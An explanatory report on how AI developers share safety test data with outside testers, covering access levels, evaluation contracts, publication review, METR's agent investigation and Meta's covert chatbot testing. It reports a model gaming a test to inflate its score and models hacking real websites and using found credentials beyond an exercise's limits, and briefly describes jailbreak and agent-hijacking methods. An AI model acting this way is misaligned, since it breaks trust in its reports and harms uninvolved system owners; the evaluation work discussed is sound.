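# How AI developers share safety test data with outside contractors: consent, data protection and trust

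## Who tests AI models for developers, and what data changes hands

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pay or invite outsiders to attack a model before release, rate its answers, write test questions for it and compare it with rival products. Some of these outsiders are contractors, firms that charge a fee for testing, rating or data collection and use contract workers to do it. Others are external evaluators, organisations that test a model and form their own judgement of it, whether or not anyone pays them. All of them need material that a developer would normally keep private, and they create more of it as they work.

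Red-teaming means trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. For example, testers of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E got around its block on sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for things that look like the forbidden subject. OpenAI strengthened the block before release, according to the company's own account of its methods, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

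A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In September 2026 the data-labelling company Scale AI gave six models 1,849 prompts about computer attacks and counted the harmful answers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the worst performer, a model whose files anyone can download, gave harmful answers 44% of the time, while the two best did so less than 1% of the time. Safety test data is everything that such a test uses or produces: access to the model, prompts, answers, logs, scores and answer keys.

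### Why developers use outsiders

The most obvious reason to use outside testers is their expertise. Working scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments. Governments have specialists in intelligence analysis and national security whom a software company would struggle to hire. Developers also use outsiders to get more testers. Before launching GPT-4o, a model with speech input and output, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them, according to the company's entry in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

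Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts increase trust in test results by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. How much they do so depends on who chose them, who pays them and who can stop them from publishing.

The law also pushes developers gently towards outside testing. *Article 55* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document adversarial testing, but the European Commission's *Recital 114* allows that testing to be internal. The EU's Code of Practice for such models goes further by requiring signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any evaluators after reasonable efforts, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a comparison of eight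 developers. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, as DLA Piper (2025) explains, but this reporting duty does not oblige them to commission outside testing.

### Five kinds of outside party

Non-profit evaluators choose their own methods and usually want to publish. The best-known example is METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own and whether developers could lose control of them. Donors provide most of its funding, and a contract with the European AI Office provides a little more. METR takes no money from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from them. OpenAI has also given METR reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate steps, which ordinary users do not see in full.

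Government institutes are publicly funded and test models under voluntary agreements with developers. The most relevant here are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. CAISI sets its own tests, and evaluators from other parts of government may take part, so a developer that agrees to share a model with CAISI may in practice be sharing it with several agencies.

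Commercial security testers, such as Irregular, which tests OpenAI's models for hacking ability, sell skill in breaking into systems. They may get a model with lowered safeguards, because they would learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refused to attack anything. The developer normally pays and agrees the scope, while the tester designs the exercise. OpenAI writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result.

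Data-labelling and outsourcing firms supply large numbers of people to write prompts, rate answers and grade conversations against a rulebook. Scale AI does this for developers, other businesses and public bodies. The client pays and makes the final decision on what counts as a good or bad answer, although the contractor may draft the rules. These firms are the least publicly visible of the outside parties. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that OpenAI disclosed neither its main sources of new human-written data for building models nor the instructions it gives them.

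Developers recruit some testers individually, including biologists, lawyers, speakers of a particular language and amateurs who are good at tricking chatbots. The developer offers to pay them for their time and decides how much freedom they have. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of specialists a "helpful-only" model, a version trained to answer any request, and asked them to try biological scenarios of their own. The specialists then scored how much the model would help a novice.

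Several of these groups can test the same release. The Future of Life Institute lists nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5, including METR, both government institutes and Microsoft's red team. Its entries for Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba record no mention of outside testing.

### The course of a testing job

When a developer hires a contractor to test, for example, whether a new model would help someone attack a computer network, the two sides first agree on which dangers to test and what counts as a failure. Scale's version of this scope has eight categories of attacker capability, 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate and a written scoring framework. If the contractor is to judge the model by the developer's own rules, it also needs those rules in some detail, so the developer may well share a confidential document before it shares the model.

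The developer then gives the tester access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access lets a tester send prompts and read answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives the tester full access to the internals and the ability to retrain the model. Deeper access makes tests less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also makes a leak more likely to expose something valuable.

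This step produces account credentials, lists of authorised people and a secret that is easy to overlook, which is that the model exists. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how staff give each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and use it even among colleagues who know which model it is. METR also warns staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, since a listener can work out by elimination what they do have access to.

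Access also includes the time testers are given. Under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is enough time to run existing tests but rarely enough to build new ones.

Prompting creates the most hazardous material in testing. A tester may split an attack into harmless-looking pieces or invent a cover story, and others could reuse whatever works. Ahmad and colleagues call such findings information hazards, because a little-known trick can speed up misuse once it becomes public.

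Every exchange also leaves a log, possibly on both the developer's servers and the tester's. The developer wants the prompts so that it can fix the model. But an evaluator with a private set of questions wants to keep them from the developer, because a model trained on those questions will get a score that overstates its ability, a problem known as contamination. Under the EU Code, signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without the evaluator's express permission. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic uses settings that retain no data for external evaluations, and OpenAI offers them on request where technically feasible.

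MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an August 2026 test of Google's Gemini in which Google never saw the prompts and the evaluator, AVERI, never saw the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Only AVERI decrypted and graded the results, but both sides still had to trust some parts of the process that Google ran.

Scale's graders score the logs in two steps. They first rate what the user asked for, before reading the reply, because a request looks more malicious after a dangerous reply than after a harmless one. They then rate how much closer the reply brought the user to causing harm. For example, working code that scans for weaknesses is a medium-level finding if the user wanted to check their own software, but a critical one if the user named a target.

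A score can be very misleading without the logs behind it. METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the test, which the score alone could not have shown. The estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

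The tester's report to the developer includes the worst examples the tester found, with severity ratings and notes on how to reproduce them. Under the terms of the contract, the developer may publish a shorter version in its system card, the document it releases alongside a new model.

The data usually remains after the job ends. OpenAI had GPT-4 generate more prompts like those red-teamers had written for DALL-E 3, then turned the enlarged set into an automatic test. It also used the range of voices and accents in its GPT-4o red-teaming recordings to build later evaluations. Deletion is the worst-documented step. The promises that the Future of Life Institute collected concern logs held by the developer. METR's published account of its own safeguards covers passwords, devices, monitoring and who may read a transcript, but gives no deadline for deleting transcripts.

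### How much a developer can share: the 2025 government tests

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with UK AISI and CAISI. Both accounts are flattering to the companies, but they are specific about what the companies handed over.

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave UK AISI access from May 2025 onwards to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute received unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, helpful-only models with certain guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the separate models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned the testers' accounts. The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. CAISI found two flaws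 in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. It combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that detect attempts to get round a model's rules. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied models ranging from unprotected to fully guarded, along with details of the safeguards' design, known weaknesses and specific prohibited requests. Testers could also see the filters' scores directly, which is a large advantage because an attacker can then tell whether each change of wording helped. One of the resulting attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only the weakness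 it exposed.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that the companies had also given access to training data and that OpenAI's test models had no guardrails. Neither company's post mentions training data, and OpenAI's refers only to "certain guardrails". The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms the general account, including access to non-public tools and details of safeguards.

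Most of this model access was still black-box on the scale that Charnock and colleagues propose. Helpful-only models, visible reasoning and disabled filters all count as black-box, and only the live filter scores count as grey-box. Neither company lists its weights among the things it shared. A developer can therefore explain in great detail how its defences work while keeping the model on its own servers. That explanation is still sensitive. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would have had none of these advantages, which is also why a leak of the same material would be serious.

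### Whose agreement is at issue

In the government tests, the company whose model was attacked had agreed to everything. But a contractor may also run prompts through a chatbot made by its client's rival to see how the client's product compares, and the rival may not know.

Users are a second group affected by this sharing. Their conversations make good test material because they show what people actually ask, but users may not have expected a contractor to read them.

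Contract workers and individual testers have to think like attackers and read what the model produces, which can harm them psychologically. Ahmad and colleagues recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental health support. Consent also matters for the data testers contribute, because someone who records their voice for one test may not expect it to be used in later ones.

The last group is outsiders whom a test affects by accident. In July 2026 Irregular told OpenAI that, during an exercise that should have had no internet connection, a model had broken into a real website because the fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The model also found and used credentials for the site, OpenAI (2026) reported. The site's owner had not agreed to take part in the test. Some rules for testers address this problem. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, which rewards people who report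 flaws, requires certain tests involving outside services to comply with those services' terms.

| Kind of data | Whose agreement is at issue | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models and versions without guardrails | The company whose model it is | Who may use them, for how long, and who may know that they exist? |
| Safeguard designs, filter scores and internal policies | The company whose model it is | How much does a tester need, and what could an attacker do with a leaked copy? |
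| Private test questions and answer keys | The evaluator that wrote them, and the company whose model they test | May the developer keep them or train on them? |
| Answers from a rival's chatbot | The rival company | Do its terms of service allow the test? |
| Real conversations | The users who wrote them | Did users know that a contractor might read them? |
| Testers' prompts, ratings and voices | The workers | Did they know what they would see, and how long the client would reuse their work? |
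| Data or passwords from a real system that a test reaches by mistake | The system's owner | Who must tell the owner, and who repairs the damage? |

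## What the contracts say about access, secrecy and publication

Agreements between developers and evaluators are usually confidential, but in a November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test models before release. The excerpts deal mostly with secrecy and publication. Several evaluators have since described other terms of their agreements, so readers can now examine, clause by clause, what the developer protects and what the evaluator gives up.

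### Scope and depth of access

The scope clause sets which model the evaluator will test, for which dangers and for how long. A developer wants it narrow, because every extra question takes up staff time and may delay a launch. But a narrow scope prevents the evaluator from pursuing evidence that leads outside it.

Until recently, outside testers often received a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, thinks this is too late because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. A model with the wrong goals could do serious damage inside the company, for example by sabotaging the training of its successor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend on things a tester cannot learn from the model alone,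 such as whether the company's monitoring covers everything the model does.

Outside testing can also happen before a model's safeguards are final. In April 2026 OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's defences against misuse for hacking, but UK AISI could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues, reasonably, that this left the public with only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

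A better scope clause would name the claim the evaluator is checking, such as "our monitors catch sabotage", and allow a retest if the developer changes anything relevant before launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a design of this kind, in which developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

Developers and testers negotiate the depth of access separately. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are more or less ready for the public, and it offers deeper access when it considers this necessary. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, could become if an attacker retrained them. It did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the method over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the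 others. OpenAI said it chose this arrangement because few outside organisations have the infrastructure for such experiments. That is a fair reason, but the reviewers had to rely on results that OpenAI had produced.

Developers have good reasons to keep the final say over access to their most sensitive systems, but an evaluator should at least be free to tell readers what it asked for and did not get. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has secured that right in its latest agreement with OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will report which of its requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions.

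### Confidentiality

Before testing starts, evaluators sign a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's agreement covers "any information, materials or knowledge regarding OpenAI and its business" that the evaluator obtains through the job, whatever the evaluator produces, and the terms of the agreement itself. The evaluator may use all of this only to perform services for OpenAI.

Developers have good reason to keep the details of an unreleased model secret, because rivals would want them and an evaluator that works with several developers could accidentally reveal them. It is much harder to justify keeping the terms of the agreement secret. Those terms would not help anyone build a weapon or copy a model, and readers need them to judge how independent the evaluator was.

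The duty does not cover information that was already public, that the tester already had, or that came legitimately from someone else. In one of the excerpts, the duty also ends after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. A warning about a particular model will usually be obsolete by then. A narrower clause would list the secrets, such as weights, training methods and launch dates, and leave the tester free to discuss everything else, including the contract's terms.

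### Publication review

Publication review is the developer's right to see, and sometimes to limit, what an evaluator publishes. OpenAI lets testers use their work for research and academic publication if the use is non-commercial, it reveals no confidential information without written permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing first.

The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of any model or model version that is not yet publicly available on the proposed date of publication. If a tester examines an early version in May, the results may still be confidential after a launch in August, because OpenAI may launch a different version. Publishing results from a helpful-only model that stays inside the company requires OpenAI's permission even after the public version is out.

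OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause does not list grounds for refusal or set a deadline for the company's response. An evaluator that wants to publish before a launch could miss it while waiting for approval. OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo and Irregular among the work it has approved, but outsiders cannot tell how many reports it has blocked or how much the published ones changed during review.

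A narrower clause would give the developer a fixed number of days to mark specific passages as confidential or wrong, and would let the evaluator publish if the developer didn't reply in that time. The evaluator would decide whether the passages marked as wrong were actually wrong.

### Ownership, security and deletion

Under OpenAI's wording, either the tester "retains" the right to use its work or OpenAI "licenses back" that right, so under some agreements OpenAI owns the prompts and results and testers use them under license. Ownership lets a developer fix its model without asking permission, but it may also let the developer train on an evaluator's private questions, which would contaminate later tests. A fairer split would let the developer use successful attacks to fix the model, while the evaluator kept any questions it planned to reuse.

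Encryption can provide some of this protection instead of a contract. In the Gemini test described earlier, Google could not see AVERI's prompts. MINT Research reports that Google DeepMind's researchers said this guarantee will matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

OpenAI's testers must take "all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information. This standard is vague, which is alarming for a small non-profit because it may not learn what was reasonable until after a leak. A list of specific controls would be better for both sides. Alternatively, the developer can keep the data on its premises and bring the evaluators to it, an arrangement known as an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this lets evaluators see more while keeping security tighter. The drawback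 is that evaluators work on machines the developer provides and need its agreement to use their own tools.

OpenAI's published excerpts set an end date for secrecy but include no terms on deleting copies of the data. A developer has good reason to want outsiders to delete transcripts soon after a job, because a forgotten copy can still leak. But an evaluator that deletes everything cannot defend its findings if somebody disputes them. A sensible clause would set a date for both sides to delete raw data and exempt the evidence behind published findings.

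### Payment

OpenAI pays testers in money or in free use of its models, which gives it a supply of testers who can afford to keep doing the work. Its promise not to tie payment to the result rules out the most obvious pressure, but a tester may still hope for another contract. A stricter clause would fix the whole fee in advance, require the developer to pay even if it objects to the report, and make the amount public.

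### Liability and warnings of danger

People who attack a computer system, even to help its owner, may break the law or the terms of their account. Companies deal with this by offering a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testers who follow stated rules. On the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, OpenAI has promised safe harbour for security research that follows its guidelines. This condition protects the company from reckless testing, but a tester who breaks a guideline by mistake cannot be sure of protection. A narrower condition would require only that the tester acted in good faith. An evaluation contract also needs to settle who pays if a test damages someone else's system.

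An evaluator may also find a danger that the public or a government ought to know about. OpenAI asks people who report flaws in its systems not to publicise the details while it works on a fix, and it promises to keep their reports confidential in return. When OpenAI finds flaws in other companies' software, its policy allows it to tell government agencies or the public without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances, and it does not commit to a strict timetable. An evaluator could fairly ask for the same right. The contract excerpts let a tester disclose what a law or a court requires, if OpenAI can take part in the proceedings. They contain no exception for a tester who wants to warn a regulator voluntarily, so that tester would have to rely on whatever protection the general law gives.

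Employees also have confidentiality duties. According to press reports of 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside group. The researchers denied it. Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and staff who have seen colleagues dismissed after such an accusation will probably want written permission before they say much.

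### METR's six days at OpenAI

An investigation by METR in the summer of 2026 illustrates how these clauses work together. In July, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then went to OpenAI to examine the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

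OpenAI chose the period that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how the company was investigating and fixing the problem. The original plan allowed two days on the premises. After the investigators raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning.

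METR thinks the extra data greatly strengthened the report, and it praises OpenAI for sharing it. The extra visits suggest that the original two days were far too short. According to The Decoder's summary, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs much more. Investigators should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. But METR accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public the basic facts sooner.

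METR took no fee, as usual, but it used roughly $400,000 of free API credits for running OpenAI's models. It needed them partly because three people could not read so many long transcripts and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. Without the credits, METR would have had to find a large sum elsewhere or do much less.

OpenAI and METR agreed at the start that METR could publish an outline of the scope and terms. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. Citing intellectual property, it limited METR to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had contained more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others and labelled them as paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some numbers.

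METR states on the front page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Without this statement, on which METR has staked its reputation, readers would have no idea whether the missing material was trivial or damning.

OpenAI influenced the report through comments on the draft as well as redactions. In response, METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. METR admits in a footnote that it was conscious it might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and editing. It stands by its substantive claims. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the footnote also shows that an evaluator that refuses a fee can still have future access to lose.

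### The agreements of November 2026

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company, after a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the systems meant to control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and manipulation.

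Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this arrangement hard to distinguish from contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but it is odd for a company to seek an independent assessment from an evaluator it might one day buy.

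Apollo and Transluce have both explained what OpenAI may keep out of their reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion. It may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

The rules for conversations with employees are tighter. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. OpenAI has also approved a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI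 told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list.

Transluce must show OpenAI its report before release, and OpenAI may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about any such model. This is a serious restriction if Apollo is right that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce can, however, say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, and its complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

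These powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. Transluce lists redaction as a restriction on its editorial control. If it disagrees with a request, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the board committee, so people within OpenAI's own structure hear every appeal.

Even so, these terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. Evaluators can now discuss their conditions openly, and Apollo's agreement rules out one bad reason for redaction. The terms still fall well short of what Altman promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could see OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

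Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, soon complained that OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training". Researchers at Nightingale fear that Apollo may be unable to reach a definitive result (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI calls the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 5 December 2026). The full agreement would presumably settle who is right, which is another reason to publish such agreements.

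Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the pilot's conditions and limitations publicly as an essential part of the pilot. That right lets Apollo warn readers that it has seen too little, but does not give it more access.

### Should the tested company review the report?

There are reasonable arguments for letting developers review reports before publication. Without that review, a developer would share less and the evaluator would learn less. Reports can contain trade secrets, and test records may name people who never agreed to appear in them. Some findings would also help criminals. In a post that the UK's AISI summarises, the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute argues for "selective disclosure". It says evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and method, but withhold things like data on biological weapons and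 successful tricks for getting round safeguards.

The company reviewing a report has an interest in its conclusions, and it can weaken a damaging conclusion without deleting it. Removing the evidence makes a conclusion much less convincing to readers, and changes of emphasis and tone can make a serious problem sound routine. There is no sign that this happened to METR's report in August, but METR's terms would have allowed much of it. Intellectual property is an especially convenient reason for a redaction because outsiders cannot check whether the missing figure was valuable.

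On balance, the reasons for letting developers review reports support a much narrower power than the one in OpenAI's 2025 excerpts. Trade secrets and personal data justify removing particular facts, but not vetoing the whole report. The developer knows its own systems best and will catch real mistakes, but it needs only a chance to comment to do that. A government institute such as UK AISI, which has no product to sell, could also identify dangerous detail.

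### Remedies

Redaction statements take almost no effort to write, and every evaluator should publish one, but readers have to trust the evaluator's opinion of what was important. It would help if somebody independent held the full report. Transluce describes the committee that will receive its unredacted findings as independent, but it is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's own board.

Fixed review periods limit how long a developer can delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which is time to fix findings before publication. A company needs this time if a report describes an attack that still works. It has a weaker claim if the finding is that its staff ignored warnings, because no attacker can exploit that directly. In both cases, the period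 should have an end date that the developer cannot extend on its own. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A regular timetable would make it harder for a developer to hold back an awkward report until after a launch.

Refusing payment removes one incentive, but evaluators still need money, and donations are unpredictable. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pool their money in a common AI Assessment Fund, so that an evaluator depends less on the company it is testing. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, start the fund. This is practical but not ideal. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate", and so far its members have largely decided for themselves when that is. A fund would do more for independence if someone other than the developers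 chose the evaluators.

Common standards would make agreements easier to compare. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes one, AEF-1, on minimum operating conditions for evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. If other evaluators did the same, readers would no longer have to piece the terms together from blog posts and social media threads. AVERI has defined four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits and, as MINT Research notes, argues that a credible audit depends on deep access. A standard can make it harder to present a shallow assessment as a deep one, although developers can still refuse to grant deep access.

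All these remedies work better on publication than on scope, because an evaluator can protest if a developer deletes a paragraph from its report, but not if the developer withholds a record the evaluator never knew existed. The scope clause is therefore the most powerful one in the contract, and developers largely control it.

### Legal duties

The law could set minimum terms, and Europe has gone some way towards this. Signatories to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice are expected to bring in independent evaluators in most cases. The Code also includes a guideline of 20 business days and limits on the use of evaluators' test logs, both described earlier. These provisions directly concern scope and ownership, and an evaluator with little bargaining power can use them as a starting point in negotiations.

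California's SB 53 only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company that used no outside evaluators may be embarrassed to say so, but the disclosure is less useful for judging a company that lists several. For example, a statement that METR tested a model means little unless readers also know what METR could see and what it was free to publish.

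## Testing a competitor's chatbot without its permission

The contracts described so far work only if the company being tested agrees to the test. But anyone can test a chatbot by opening an ordinary account, and the company that runs it may never find out. Meta tested three competitors' chatbots this way at once, using contract workers who pretended to be children.

### The Cannes project

WIRED revealed on 29 June 2026 that Meta had been testing competitors' chatbots (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« Benchmarks de sécurité de l'IA »*). Meta called the project Cannes, and the outsourcing firm Covalen managed it. Hundreds of contract workers opened accounts with false birth dates that made them appear under 18. They sent prompts and images to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. The Next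 Web's summary of WIRED's findings, *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, adds that the work was still going on as of 21 April 2026 and that none of the three companies knew about it.

In one round, which ended in August 2025, the workers sent more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED also examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds of these dealt with suicide and self-harm, hundreds more with eating disorders, and at least 239 with sex or romance. Others covered drugs, swearing and racial slurs. Many were written as if by a child in serious trouble. According to *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026), the images included pills, knives and medical pictures. A separate spreadsheet listed the fake profiles with their email addresses, passwords and birth dates.

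The project's description suggests that Meta wanted to see whether the chatbots would answer requests from a minor that they are supposed to refuse, according to ThePrint's *Meta asked workers to pose as minors*. An internal Covalen document described the work as "comprehensive AI safety benchmarking" and the results as useful for "model comparison and compliance".

The public knows far more about the test prompts than about how the chatbots responded. ThePrint mentions one exchange in which a chatbot refused to tell a supposed high-school student where to get cocaine. Google said its own checks showed Gemini responding in line with company policies. Nobody has published a failure rate for any of the three chatbots. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* points out that the documents WIRED reviewed do not show what Meta did with the data.

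Many of the workers disliked the job. One told WIRED they had seen "a lot of things I wish I hadn't". Another said everyone they knew on the project was shocked by some of the prompts and expected to get into trouble, according to *ChatGPT这些翻车回答，居然是Meta找外包干的* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Some feared they were creating or storing illegal material, although two lawyers who reviewed examples for WIRED thought the material was not illegal. One worker worried that the project was a way to quietly take data from rivals and feed it into Meta's own systems.

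### Meta's defence

Meta does not deny the project. A spokesperson called it "responsible, industry-standard practice" that helps to make chatbots safe and suitable for users' ages. Spelled out, the defence has three premises:

1. AI developers routinely compare their chatbots with those of their competitors.
2. To find out how a chatbot treats children, a company has to test it under realistic conditions.
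3. Meta does not train its own models on the results.

Meta asserted the first and third of these directly. Its statements about age imply the second, and the project makes little sense without it.

Developers compare their products with rivals'. The Next Web recalls a Business Insider report that contractors working on Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, compared its answers with ChatGPT's and rewrote them to match or beat ChatGPT's. In August 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had been comparing Anthropic's model Claude with its own models, including on prompts about self-harm. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access for breaking its terms, but promised to keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, which it described as standard across the industry. OpenAI also described such testing as standard, so it has weak grounds to complain that a competitor compared products. It has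 stronger grounds to complain that the competitor disguised its access, because Anthropic could identify OpenAI's access and switch it off.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, reviewed a sample of the Cannes prompts and a summary of the project. According to 爱范儿, Chowdhury accepts that comparative data are useful but thinks that a months-long project on this scale, using fake children's accounts and hidden from the companies, goes beyond what people in the field normally mean by industry-standard evaluation. Chowdhury said that in such a project "safety becomes a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices".

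The scale of the testing seems the least troubling part. A chatbot can answer the same question differently on different occasions, so a test with 50 prompts could easily miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand conversations. In a product that millions of teenagers use, such a failure would still happen often. Hiding who was testing and keeping the findings private are harder to defend as normal practice. Meta would need to cite other companies that did both, and its statement to WIRED cited none.

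The argument from realism is stronger, because a chatbot may apply different rules to a minor's account, and a tester can only see those rules from such an account. Using real children would be much worse than using adults who pose as them. But it is unclear how realistic Cannes was. Some of the worst reported harms developed over long periods. The Decoder mentions a 14-year-old who died after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI chatbot over several months. Workers who paste prepared prompts into a chatbot and log the replies will not learn much about such a relationship.

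Character.AI also changed its age settings during the project. It announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. What Meta learned about the service in August was therefore out of date three months later, at least for users whose ages Character.AI had identified correctly.

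Meta's assurance about training may well be true, but a developer can learn a lot from a rival's answers without training on them. Ticong notes that the replies could show Meta when other chatbots refuse, when they direct a user to help and where their safeguards fail, and that Meta could use this to shape its own internal rules. Better rules might protect a very large number of teenagers on Instagram and WhatsApp. They would also improve a product that competes with those chatbots, so the safety and commercial benefits are hard to separate.

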